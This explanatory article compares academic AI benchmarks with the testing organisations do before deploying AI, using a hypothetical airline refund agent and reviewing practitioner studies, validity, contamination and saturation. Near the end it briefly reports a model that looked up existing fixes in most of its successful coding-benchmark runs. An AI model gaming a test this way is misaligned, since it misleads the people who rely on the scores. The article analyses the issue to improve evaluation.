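# Academic AI benchmarks and the evaluation that organisations need before deploying AI

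## What is an AI benchmark, and how does testing a system for use differ?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models or systems. Benchmarking is one kind of evaluation, and evaluation covers any planned way of gathering evidence about how an AI system behaves. Researchers have published benchmarks for many tasks, such as translation, object detection, question answering and programming, and AI companies quote the scores when they release a new model.

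An organisation about to deploy AI needs to know whether its particular system is good enough for the intended use. For example, an airline may want an AI agent, a system that takes several steps with tools to complete a task, to answer customers and issue refunds. The airline needs to know whether this agent works well enough with its own bookings, fare rules and passengers to be released, and whether it will still work well enough after the next change. A model's rank on a public leaderboard is only indirect evidence of this.

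### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which people take to represent some task or ability and a research community adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. Later writers on the subject have mostly adapted this definition. The task is a particular specification of a problem, as the dataset represents it. The metric summarises performance as a single number, and the model with the best number is "state of the art" on that task.

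ImageNet, a well-known computer vision benchmark, is one of the simplest. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes the most widely used version as more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, with each image belonging to exactly one class. Each test item is a photograph and the name of its class. The model assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 classes, and the item counts as correct if the right class gets the highest probability. The metric is the error rate, so a model that mislabels 150 of 1,000 test photographs scores 15%.

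SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI that writes software, has items that are harder to mark. Each one is a real problem report from a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The AI has to change the project's code to fix the problem, and automatic tests determine whether the change passes. In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM, Google software engineer Satish Chandra lists the benchmark's weaknesses: the items come from just 12 projects, all written in Python; some reports already contain a sketch of the solution; and some tests do not check thoroughly that the problem is fixed.

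A pass on SWE-bench means that certain tests ran without failing. Concluding that the AI fixed the problem goes beyond that result, and concluding that it is good at software engineering goes much further. Whether such conclusions are justified is a question of construct validity, the extent to which a score is evidence about the quality the test is meant to measure. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the task and metric as an operationalisation, a concrete stand-in for a more abstract problem that researchers want to solve. Raji and colleagues accept that such stand-ins are useful, but object to treating any one of them as a measure of "general" vision or language ability, because every dataset is specific, finite and drawn from a particular context.

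### What benchmarks are for

Raji and colleagues trace benchmarks back to the way buyers chose office computers. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation's Standard EDP Reports gave measurements of how machines performed on prototype tasks, so buyers didn't have to compare vendors' feature lists one by one. By 1976 the US government was using libraries of mock programs in its own procurement.

The research use of benchmarks dates from the 1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework, first for speech recognition and machine translation. It combined a public set of training data, a group of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scored their submissions. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now score an experiment every hour. Breakthroughs stayed rare, but everyone could see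 small gains accumulate. In face recognition, by contrast, nobody could make an informed comparison before a US programme called FERET started in 1993, because so few research groups had tested on a common set of images.

These aims explain much of the form of today's benchmarks. To compare models, researchers have to test them all on the same items, and to track progress, they have to keep those items unchanged for years. Other laboratories have to be able to repeat published results, so *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) makes replication part of the formal specification of a benchmark. Developers also want scores while they are still building a model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) observes that AI providers see benchmarks as a fairly cheap and quick way to get this feedback, because the tests run without direct human involvement.

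*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) adds that a benchmark is supposed to be a representative sample as well as a fixed one. A buyer therefore needs to know what the sample represents. A sample of GitHub problem reports may or may not represent programming in general, but it does not represent the messages passengers send to an airline after a cancelled flight.

### What the airline has to decide

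Suppose a passenger with a non-refundable ticket writes that the airline cancelled the flight and asks for a refund. The agent has to find the booking, confirm the cancellation, read the rule for cancelled flights, work out the amount, pay it to the right card and explain all this clearly to the passenger. If the flight left on time, the agent has to refuse.

The airline bought access to a model that it did not train. A model is the trained network alone, before anyone adds instructions, tools, data or safeguards. The software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step is called a scaffold. The system is everything the passenger deals with: the model, the airline's instructions, the tools for looking up bookings and paying refunds, the policy documents, the limit on how much the agent may pay out, and the chat window. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues,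 2026), a study of teams that build products on language models, makes the same distinction between model-level evaluation, which relies mostly on benchmarks, and product-level evaluation, which covers the complete system in the setting where people use it.

Faults can sit anywhere in the system. Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues (2025), in *Stop chasing AI benchmarks*, mention a company that tested a chatbot for staff questions about human resources and found that many of the wrong answers came from flawed updates to the company's own data. A stronger model would presumably have passed on the same bad data. (This is a single anonymous case in an opinion column, and some of the companies in the column are clients of the writers' employers. It shows that such faults occur and gives no idea how often.)

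The airline has four decisions to make, and each needs different evidence. Choosing which model to buy is closest to what benchmarks do, and public scores can help shorten the list. But the airline still needs to compare the models inside its own scaffold, taking price and speed into account. Candelon and colleagues point out that most popular benchmarks set no time limit, while a customer in a live chat will not wait long.

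Ranking models does not settle whether to release the agent. The best of five models may still make too many mistakes with other people's money, and the third best may be good enough and cheaper. The airline needs an acceptance criterion, a result fixed in advance that the system must reach before release.

After release, the supplier may replace the model with a newer version, a manager may edit the refund policy, or a developer may reword the agent's instructions. To check whether a change broke anything, the airline reruns the same test cases and compares the results with earlier ones, which software engineers call a regression test. An auditor or regulator may later want to know why the airline thought the agent was safe to release, so the airline needs a record of which version it tested, which cases and criterion it used, and what failed.

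### From a quality to a pass mark

People who argue about whether an AI system is "good" are often arguing about several things at once. Van der Maden and colleagues' paper has terms that help to separate them. A construct is the quality of interest, such as usefulness or fairness. A measurement turns the construct into something observable, like a user's rating or an expert's judgement. A metric is a measurement that yields a number, and a criterion is the level that number has to reach.

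Problems can arise at any of these points. A Google team wanted to know whether podcasts with AI-written scripts were entertaining. The construct was clear enough, but the team had trouble measuring it because yes-or-no ratings and agree-to-disagree scales both proved inadequate. "Helpfulness" has too many possible measures. A team can use the share of tasks completed, satisfaction scores or quality ratings, and each picks up something the others miss.

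For the airline, let the construct be correct refund decisions. Experts go through a batch of test requests and establish which refunds are due, and the airline compares their list with what the agent paid. One possible metric is the F1 score, which van der Maden and colleagues use as their example. It combines precision, P, here the share of the refunds paid that were due, with recall, R, the share of the refunds due that the agent paid:

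F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The criterion in their example is F1 > 0.95. Suppose that 100 refunds are due in the batch. One version of the agent pays 80 refunds, all of them due, so P = 1, R = 0.8 and F1 is about 0.89. Another pays 125 refunds, including all 100 that are due, so P = 0.8, R = 1 and F1 is also about 0.89. Both versions miss the criterion by the same margin, but the first refuses 20 passengers who were owed refunds, while the second pays 25 refunds that nobody was owed. The airline, its passengers and its regulator probably do not consider these errors equally bad, and someone at the airline has to choose a metric and a threshold that reflect their views. Van der Maden and colleagues make the general point that a threshold reflects values about what level of performance is acceptable.

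Benchmarks mostly have no pass mark, because researchers can rank systems without one. Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark includes a dataset and a metric but no pass mark.

| | Academic benchmark | The airline's own evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | A model, often in a standard scaffold | The whole refund agent, as passengers meet it |
| Source of tasks | Public datasets, exam questions, open-source code | Customer requests, fare rules, past disputes |
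| Openness | Usually public, so that others can repeat the test | Mostly private, because cases may hold customer data |
| Scale | Large, with automatic scoring | Small, because experts have to prepare the cases |
| Metric | Usually one headline number | Several, chosen for the decision at hand |
| Pass mark | None needed for a ranking | An acceptance criterion, fixed beforehand |
| How often it is run | During development and at a model's release | Before launch and after every change |
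| Who bears the cost of error | Researchers and readers whom a ranking misleads | Passengers and the airline |

These are tendencies, and some cases are mixed. Salesforce, which sells customer relations software, built an internal benchmark around tasks like summarising service cases, so it has the form of a benchmark but is a private test of business work.

### Why neither kind of test replaces the other

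Chandra explains why product teams and researchers mostly can't share tests, starting with the product team's position. The real measure of a product is how it does with users, but those results arrive late, and some users have to put up with bad versions in the meantime. So teams build an offline substitute. Preparing cases is expensive, so they prepare only enough for a reasonable signal on the decision in front of them. In Chandra's field, an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions, always follows before launch. The offline suite may be awkward to set up, and people may have to mark some of the answers by hand, but a team can live with that at a small scale.

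Machine-learning researchers want large, automatically scored test sets with a "hill climbing" signal, meaning a score that rises in small steps as the model improves. A small, hand-marked suite built around one product does not meet those needs.

Benchmarks can also test skills that a system's users don't need. HumanEval, until recently a popular benchmark for code, consists mainly of Python puzzles like those set in job interviews, and Chandra thinks it reflects the daily work only of people preparing for such interviews. A team building a tool for reviewing colleagues' code learns little from a high score on it. Chandra offers the difference in outlook as a conjecture about software engineering and has no survey data to support it, but the reasoning applies reasonably well to refunds too.

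One of Chandra's five questions for judging a test suite shows how far apart the needs are. The question is whether the suite leaves headroom, or whether current AI already gets everything right. For a researcher, a test that every model passes has stopped being useful. The airline may want to keep exactly such a test. If the agent has refused to refund an already refunded ticket on every run for a year, the case is worth keeping for the day when an update makes the agent pay twice. (Chandra's other questions are whether the suite represents the real work, whether the answers have leaked into training data, whether it is cheap to run repeatedly, and whether the scoring is sound. The airline has to ask all of those.)

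### The thing tested: a dispute over voting answers

In autumn 2026 the main issue in a dispute about American election information was the one in the first row of the table. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, covered 63 close races, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three,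 Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, a spokesperson said that part of the research had gone through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. An API (application programming interface) is the connection through which other companies' software calls a model. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

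Anthropic said only "may", so it is unclear whether any missing safeguard would have corrected a wrong deadline. The nonprofit's comparison is more direct evidence against the idea that the API explains the errors, but it was an internal check, which outsiders cannot easily assess. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask the same questions through both routes on the same days and have graders mark the answers without knowing which route each came from.

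The objection is reasonable in principle, because companies do add election features to the product and not to the model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now drew registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. In 2024, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, election questions to Anthropic's Claude chatbot would trigger a pop-up that sent users to a voting-information website. A tester who calls the model directly could miss such features.

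The same issue had come up in an earlier test, from January 2024, in which teams that included election officials rated five models' answers to questions such as where to vote in a given zip code. They judged half of 130 answers inaccurate. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* acknowledges that APIs do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but defends testing through them because chatbots and many other products run on them. That is a good reason to use APIs when studying what developers are building on, but the approach in States United's *AI and Elections* is better suited to studying what voters see. Its testers used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. Answers from the public version of a chatbot can also vary, and NewsGuard's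 *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language, earlier conversations and the companies' own updates among the factors that can change them.

The airline is in the same position as the developer. If it buys a model through an API and writes its own instructions, it cannot assume that the model has the safeguards of the supplier's consumer chatbot. A test score for that chatbot, good or bad, may not hold for the refund agent. To learn how the agent treats passengers, the airline has to send test requests through its own chat window, with its own fare rules loaded and the refund tool connected to dummy accounts.

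## How do organisations test the AI systems they deploy?

Organisations test AI systems mostly by having people look at the outputs, and findings from interviews and surveys between 2024 and 2026 are fairly consistent on this. Teams that build products on language models rely on their own judgement, on experts and on users. They add some automatic checks, but often have no fixed set of test cases to rerun after a change. Nearly all the evidence is self-reported and comes from small or self-selected samples, so it is more useful for understanding why teams test this way than for estimating how many do.

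### What nineteen practitioners described

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketers for 45 to 60 minutes each between February and May 2025. Their organisations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500, and their products included clinical documentation and voice control in cars. Most interviewees bought access to a model and built around it, as the airline does. Van der Maden and colleagues sorted the interviewees' accounts into ten activities in three groups.

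| Group | Activity | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out tests | Informal first checks ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| | Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| | Working with domain experts | 15 |
| | Automatic tests | 13 |
| Designing tests | Working out which qualities to judge | 14 |
| | Choosing metrics | 14 |
| | Turning improvised methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Organising the work | Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 |
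| | Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| | Arguing for time and money | 10 |

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), an attempt to formalise vibe checks, defines vibe-testing as judging a model informally by trying one's own prompts or tasks on it and noticing qualities such as usefulness, clarity and tone. At the airline, a developer might type in a dozen refund requests, some polite and some furious, and read the replies. Vibe-testing can also be more orderly. One of van der Maden's interviewees, who worked on a creative-writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud and recorded the scores in a huge spreadsheet.

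User feedback was even more common, but many interviewees doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Legal research, for example, can go wrong in several ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which one occurred. Watching people use the product can reveal things that the buttons don't. In one session, a user was delighted when the software did something only roughly related to their request, which the engineers considered a bug.

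Several interviewees consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model. None ran a broad benchmark suite such as MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, to evaluate a product in production. One called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Only three used a model grader, a language model that marks another system's outputs.

Van der Maden and colleagues also list five challenges. Of the 19 interviewees, ten had trouble agreeing with colleagues on the purpose of the evaluation, thirteen struggled to define what "good" meant, thirteen didn't know which method to choose, and ten faced practical obstacles such as unstable APIs or the price of experts' time. The most common challenge, which affected 17 interviewees, was turning results into improvements. The first two challenges can lead to odd compromises. For example, one team settled on measuring "groundedness",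 meaning whether the retrieved documents support an answer, because people objected to it least.

The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so they probably reached people who already cared about evaluation. They also relied on what interviewees told them and didn't observe any testing. This sample probably makes testing look more systematic than it is.

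### Why so few teams have a test set

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a study of agents specifically, conducted between April and November 2025. It draws on interviews with 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with a pilot. It also uses an online survey, keeping the 86 of 306 valid responses that concerned systems in production or pilot use.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Pan and colleagues use "benchmark" for any curated set of tasks with expected outputs, public or private, so these teams also had no reference set. A reference set is an organisation's own test cases, with answers or marking rules that its experts have approved. Some of the fifteen were probably building one, since the interviewers list seven teams that relied on expert review while creating test sets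 from scratch. Of the five teams with a benchmark set, one wrote it from scratch and had experts label the answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material, such as logs and support tickets.

The survey also asked how teams evaluate their agents, and allowed several answers. Of the 31 people who answered, 74% said their teams used human checking, 52% model graders and 42% rule-based checks. With so few responses, the 74% could easily be off by 15 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample, which they weren't.

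Human checking also covers two different things. Some teams have experts judge outputs during development, and some have a person approve what the agent proposes once it is in use. An airline employee who signs off every refund may catch many errors, but this doesn't test the agent before release, so the 74% can't be read as the share of teams that run such tests. All the interviewed teams that used a model to grade outputs also used human review. In the arrangement the researchers describe, the grader gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-confidence responses plus a random sample of the others.

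The interviews give three reasons for the shortage of test sets:

- Regulated fields have little public data, so teams have to pay experts to make their own. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling it.
- Customers want different things. One supplier's voice agents used each client's own tools and local style of dialogue, which made a standard test impractical.
- The truth can arrive late. A team with an insurance agent learned of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

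Programming is an exception, because compilers and test suites can check code within minutes. The airline can check a refund amount against the fare rules immediately, but it may not learn of a bad explanation until a customer complains weeks later.

Teams put agents into production with little testing by restricting what they can do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half served the organisation's own employees, where mistakes are less serious. Some interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. A refund agent has to deal with the public and move money, so the airline can't rely on these restrictions as heavily, though it can cap the payments.

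Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They advise against reading their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The models that interviewees named, including Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are more than a year old. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes on many of these tasks, but public data would still be missing and feedback would still arrive late.

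### Evidence from before and since

For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. Fewer than 3% (332 people) replied, and 182 of them answered the part about language models. Among these, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, and 36.3% agreed that proper evaluation mechanisms were lacking. (Van der Maden and colleagues misreport these figures, saying that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper mechanisms.) Every team interviewed released new features to a small group first. Only 29.6% of respondents had evaluations that ran automatically on a schedule.

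In the Microsoft interviews, one participant complained that engineers treated evaluations like ordinary software tests, which all have to pass, and were alarmed by 63 failures on a test meant to find the system's limits.

In December 2025 and January 2026, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI product companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator whether they trusted their own testing. This small survey is part of *AlphaEval*, which is mainly a benchmark built from companies' real tasks. Of the 50 companies invited, 27 answered. Seventeen of these (63%) had low confidence that a new version was better after a model update or a change of prompt, and another two had none. Seven companies had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine had only a few sample answers to compare by hand, and three had structured test sets with automatic evaluation.

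These were mostly young companies, and Lu and colleagues use the results to argue for their own benchmark. They describe the confident companies as having established evaluation systems and the unconfident ones as lacking reliable mechanisms. If those descriptions were part of the answer options, the survey isn't independent evidence that better evaluation leads to more confidence.

Industry surveys give similar results, but most come from vendors. LangChain, which supplies tools for building and testing agents, reports in *State of Agent Engineering* that 59.8% of organisations running evaluations used human review and 53.3% used model graders, roughly in line with Pan and colleagues. In the same survey, 89% of respondents had some way of observing what their agents did, while only 52.4% tested them offline, on prepared cases, according to KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report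 Overview*. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) covers a November 2026 survey of 101 US executives by the research firm HFS and QualiZeal, which sells software testing. The survey found that 57% ran generative AI in production and 15% had an approach to testing built for AI.

Some organisations nevertheless rely on automatic evaluations alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems based only on automated results, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Differences in who responded may explain much of such a large drop in one month.

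The most recent academic study, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that write software. It draws on interviews with 20 builders of such agents between February and May 2026, 15 of them at large technology companies, and a later survey of 80 more. Teams increasingly set evaluation criteria before they build, and one made its own benchmarks for almost every feature.

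Yet 18 of the 20 interviewees lacked a signal they could trust. Existing tests sometimes rejected a solution that was better than the one the test writers had in mind. Two runs of an identical set-up could get different scores. Public benchmarks lost their value within about three months once developers started optimising for them, and rerunning a full evaluation after every code change was too expensive. Programming is supposed to be the easy case because code can be checked automatically, and most of these teams were well funded, so more money and automatic checking evidently don't remove the problem.

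### From a bad score to a repair

Van der Maden and colleagues call their fifth challenge the results-actionability gap: a team collects evaluation data but can't translate it into concrete improvements.

Suppose the airline runs 100 test requests and the agent decides 82 of them correctly. In one of the failures, the agent turns down the passenger with the cancelled flight because her ticket is non-refundable. There are at least three possible causes:

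- Whoever wrote the agent's instructions told it never to refund non-refundable tickets, and forgot about cancelled flights.
- The agent searched the policy documents and retrieved the wrong page, perhaps the one for passengers who change their own plans.
- The model had the right instructions and the right page, and misapplied the rule.

Whatever the cause, the passenger gets the same refusal and the case lowers the score by the same amount. But the cause determines whether the airline has to rewrite a sentence in the prompt, fix the search or change the model. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) found that most survey respondents still act on evaluation results by updating their prompts, which won't help much if the search keeps returning the wrong page. The survey received 1,048 responses, according to Yaron's *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (2026).

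The airline can start with the trace, the record of what the agent did at each step of a run. It shows which policy page the agent retrieved. It is less useful for distinguishing a badly worded instruction from a good one that the model misread, so the airline has to experiment. It reruns the 18 failed cases with the correct policy page supplied by hand and everything else unchanged. Suppose 11 now come out right, so retrieval was probably the problem in those cases. The airline then rewords the instructions and reruns the remaining seven, and four come out right. It tries the last three with another model.

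Each case needs several runs, because an agent that gets a request right two times in five can pass once by luck and appear fixed. The airline also has to rerun the 82 cases that passed, since looser instructions may lead the agent to pay refunds that customers aren't owed.

Real faults can be harder to trace. An instruction may be harmless with the right policy page and harmful with the wrong one, so neither appears to be the cause on its own. One interviewee needed a separate set of tests to find that failures came from a combination of six things. The supplier may also update the model halfway through. Lyu and colleagues use the phrase "change nothing, change everything" for this situation, in which the agent behaves differently although the team has not changed its code, prompts or tools.

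Some results are hard to act on because they are vague. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this themselves. They accepted that she was right, but they didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation.

In other cases, nobody has decided what to do with a result. One interviewee asked colleagues how they would respond to a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer was that they would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would mean withdrawing the product. This problem has little to do with language models, and tracing would not fix it. The airline can avoid it by deciding beforehand what it will do if the agent misses its acceptance criterion.

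Van der Maden and colleagues draw three strategies from teams that coped better. In the first, evaluation-by-design, the team writes down each component's most likely failure, how it would notice that failure, and what it could then adjust. One interviewee used system-theoretic process analysis, a safety-engineering method that starts from unwanted outcomes and works back to the hazards that could cause them. The hazards are turned into requirements, and every test is tied to a requirement. At the airline, the unwanted outcome might be a double payment. The system would then be required to check for earlier payments, and the test would have a passenger ask twice.

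The second is continuous sense-making, in which teams keep a shared log of odd outputs and changes, discuss it for half an hour a week, and ask experts whether an answer is wrong and why. The third is to change one thing at a time, record the effect, and then keep or undo the change.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. A few interviewees said these habits helped, and one team reported saving weeks, but nobody compared teams with and without them. Changing one thing at a time will also miss a fault that needs two repairs at once.

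### Is informal checking a sign of immaturity?

Vibe checks can be seen as a stopgap that teams use until they learn better methods. Nahar and colleagues describe manual evaluation as laborious and link improvised testing to a lack of experience and templates. Van der Maden and colleagues think that informal checking may instead be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support it and make it more systematic rather than try to replace it.

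They give four reasons. Teams have to use a general-purpose model for a specific job and usually can't retrain it. The model's outputs vary, and people may legitimately disagree about which are good. Teams can no longer tell from familiar metrics what to fix. And new evaluation frameworks often take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

The first two reasons look fairly permanent, at least for teams that rent their models. The third may or may not last. The fourth looks more temporary, and would weaken if the tools became easier to use. Many interviewees also seemed to want something better, since eleven were trying to make their improvised methods reusable. Van der Maden and colleagues respond that people with quantitative training undervalue qualitative work. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the informal checks were catching the problems that mattered.

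Their interviews can't settle this, because most of the interviewees lacked dedicated support for evaluation, and teams with plenty of support might work differently. Microsoft's teams had far more infrastructure and still relied heavily on human judgement. One of Lyu's interviewees said that exceptional programmers are distinguished largely by taste, which he or she didn't know how to define or measure. That favours the adaptation view for some qualities. But Nahar and colleagues found a clear case of immaturity in teams that asked a model grader whether generated code had correct syntax, which an ordinary program can check exactly.

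The best way to check a system probably depends on the purpose of the check. Informal checking is hard to replace for discovering failures, because nobody writes a test for a problem they haven't imagined. But it is a poor way to find out whether an update has broken the airline's refunds, because the developer types slightly different requests each time, remembers the old replies imperfectly, and loses interest long before the hundredth case. Fare rules determine the right amount for most refunds, so it would be hard to defend relying on impressions to check those amounts. People will still need to judge tone, but the airline can at least have them judge replies to the same requests before and after each update.

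### What teams need

The evidence supports some needs better than others:

- Teams need a reference set that starts small and grows. Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern in human resources, infrastructure and analytics: begin with a set of approved questions and answers, collect real interactions, and have experts review new cases. The airline could start with old refund disputes.
- They need to agree on what counts as good, and on what a bad result will lead to, before they see any results. Three quarters of Lyu's survey respondents rated it effective to design the checks before giving an agent its task.
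- They need a way to locate faults, which means keeping traces, recording versions and being able to swap one component while holding the rest still. This has the strongest support in van der Maden's interviews.
- They need to rerun tests on a schedule, and not only after their own changes, because the supplier can change the model.
- They need people with time for the work. At 19 of the 27 companies in the AlphaEval survey, developers did the testing as a side task. In the QualiZeal survey, 37% of enterprises running AI in production had no named function accountable for its quality.
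- They need cheap checks first and expensive judgement second. A program can compare a refund with the fare rules, which leaves experts free to read the explanations.
- Whether they need a dedicated evaluation platform is less clear. Automated platforms were the biggest theme in the AlphaEval companies' open answers, but one of van der Maden's interviewees thought that new platforms often took more effort to learn than they were worth.

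## How much does a public benchmark score say about performance in use?

A buyer can learn a fair amount about a model's general capability from a public benchmark score, but much less about whether a particular system will do a particular job well. Scores can be too high or too low, for reasons that vary by benchmark. Researchers have often compared public scores with other test results, but rarely with performance in the workplace.

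### Four kinds of validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat construct validity as the overall question about a benchmark, and narrower kinds of validity as ways of examining it. Suppose the airline buys a ready-made test of refund handling:

- Construct validity: in every case where a refund is due, the passenger's message happens to contain the word "cancelled". An agent could get full marks by looking for that word, so a high score would be poor evidence that it can apply fare rules.
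- Content validity is about whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the job. If every case is a whole ticket paid for with one card, the test leaves out part-used tickets, payments split between a card and a voucher, and passengers who have already had their money back.
- Ecological validity is about how closely the test resembles the real setting. The test passengers give their booking number straight away and write in full sentences. Real passengers may type three words at a departure gate and then change their minds.
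- Predictive validity is how far a score forecasts later performance in real use. The airline could test five agents in March, let each handle a small share of requests in April, and count the decisions that staff later overturn. The test has predictive validity for this job if the agents with the best scores also have the fewest overturned decisions.

A test can be good in one of these respects and bad in another. Scores on artificial puzzles might predict how well a system decides refunds if both tasks depend on careful reading, and scores on a very lifelike test might predict it badly because the answer key is wrong.

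### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with GPT-4o mini, a language model. From those, 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One main reviewer per paper answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its metric and the claims its makers based on the results.

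| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Makers defined the quality to be measured | 78.2% |
| Definition was contested (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a set answer | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
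| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Writing a correct database query from a plain-language question counts as a complete real-world task, while answering questions about what characters in an invented conversation believe counts as artificial.

Many benchmark makers also used whatever items were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A refund test in which every fare is a multiple of 100 would have the same weakness.

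The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the quality to be measured, and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that quality, for instance by testing separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination, and keep some items back.
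6. Report uncertainty when comparing models.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail for the reason the test is meant to detect.
8. Justify the link between the test and the claims.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it a generally valid measure of school mathematics. They are more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning.

Much of the coding required judgement. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which matter a great deal to buyers. It examines how researchers build and justify benchmarks. A badly justified benchmark could still predict performance in use, but someone would have to test whether it does.

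### Contamination

Contamination means that test material has reached a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of solving the problem. SWE-bench is clearly at risk because its GitHub problems and their fixes are both public. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this subset became standard in announcements of new models.

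OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out anything they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In another case, GPT-5.2 identified roughly which version of the software had introduced "edit_only", a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't call for. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but didn't estimate how many points this adds to a score.

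A model with web access can also look up the answer during the test. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, studied this on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same type. According to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

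The two results together suggest a smaller problem than the 63% alone. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score dropped by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems without looking up the fixes. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the model lost access to documentation that a programmer would legitimately consult.

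### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 42.9% of those less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 29 of the 60 were saturated overall and that the difference between age groups is not statistically significant. A benchmark's age is therefore a weak guide to whether it can still distinguish the best models.

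Benchmarks can saturate very quickly. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

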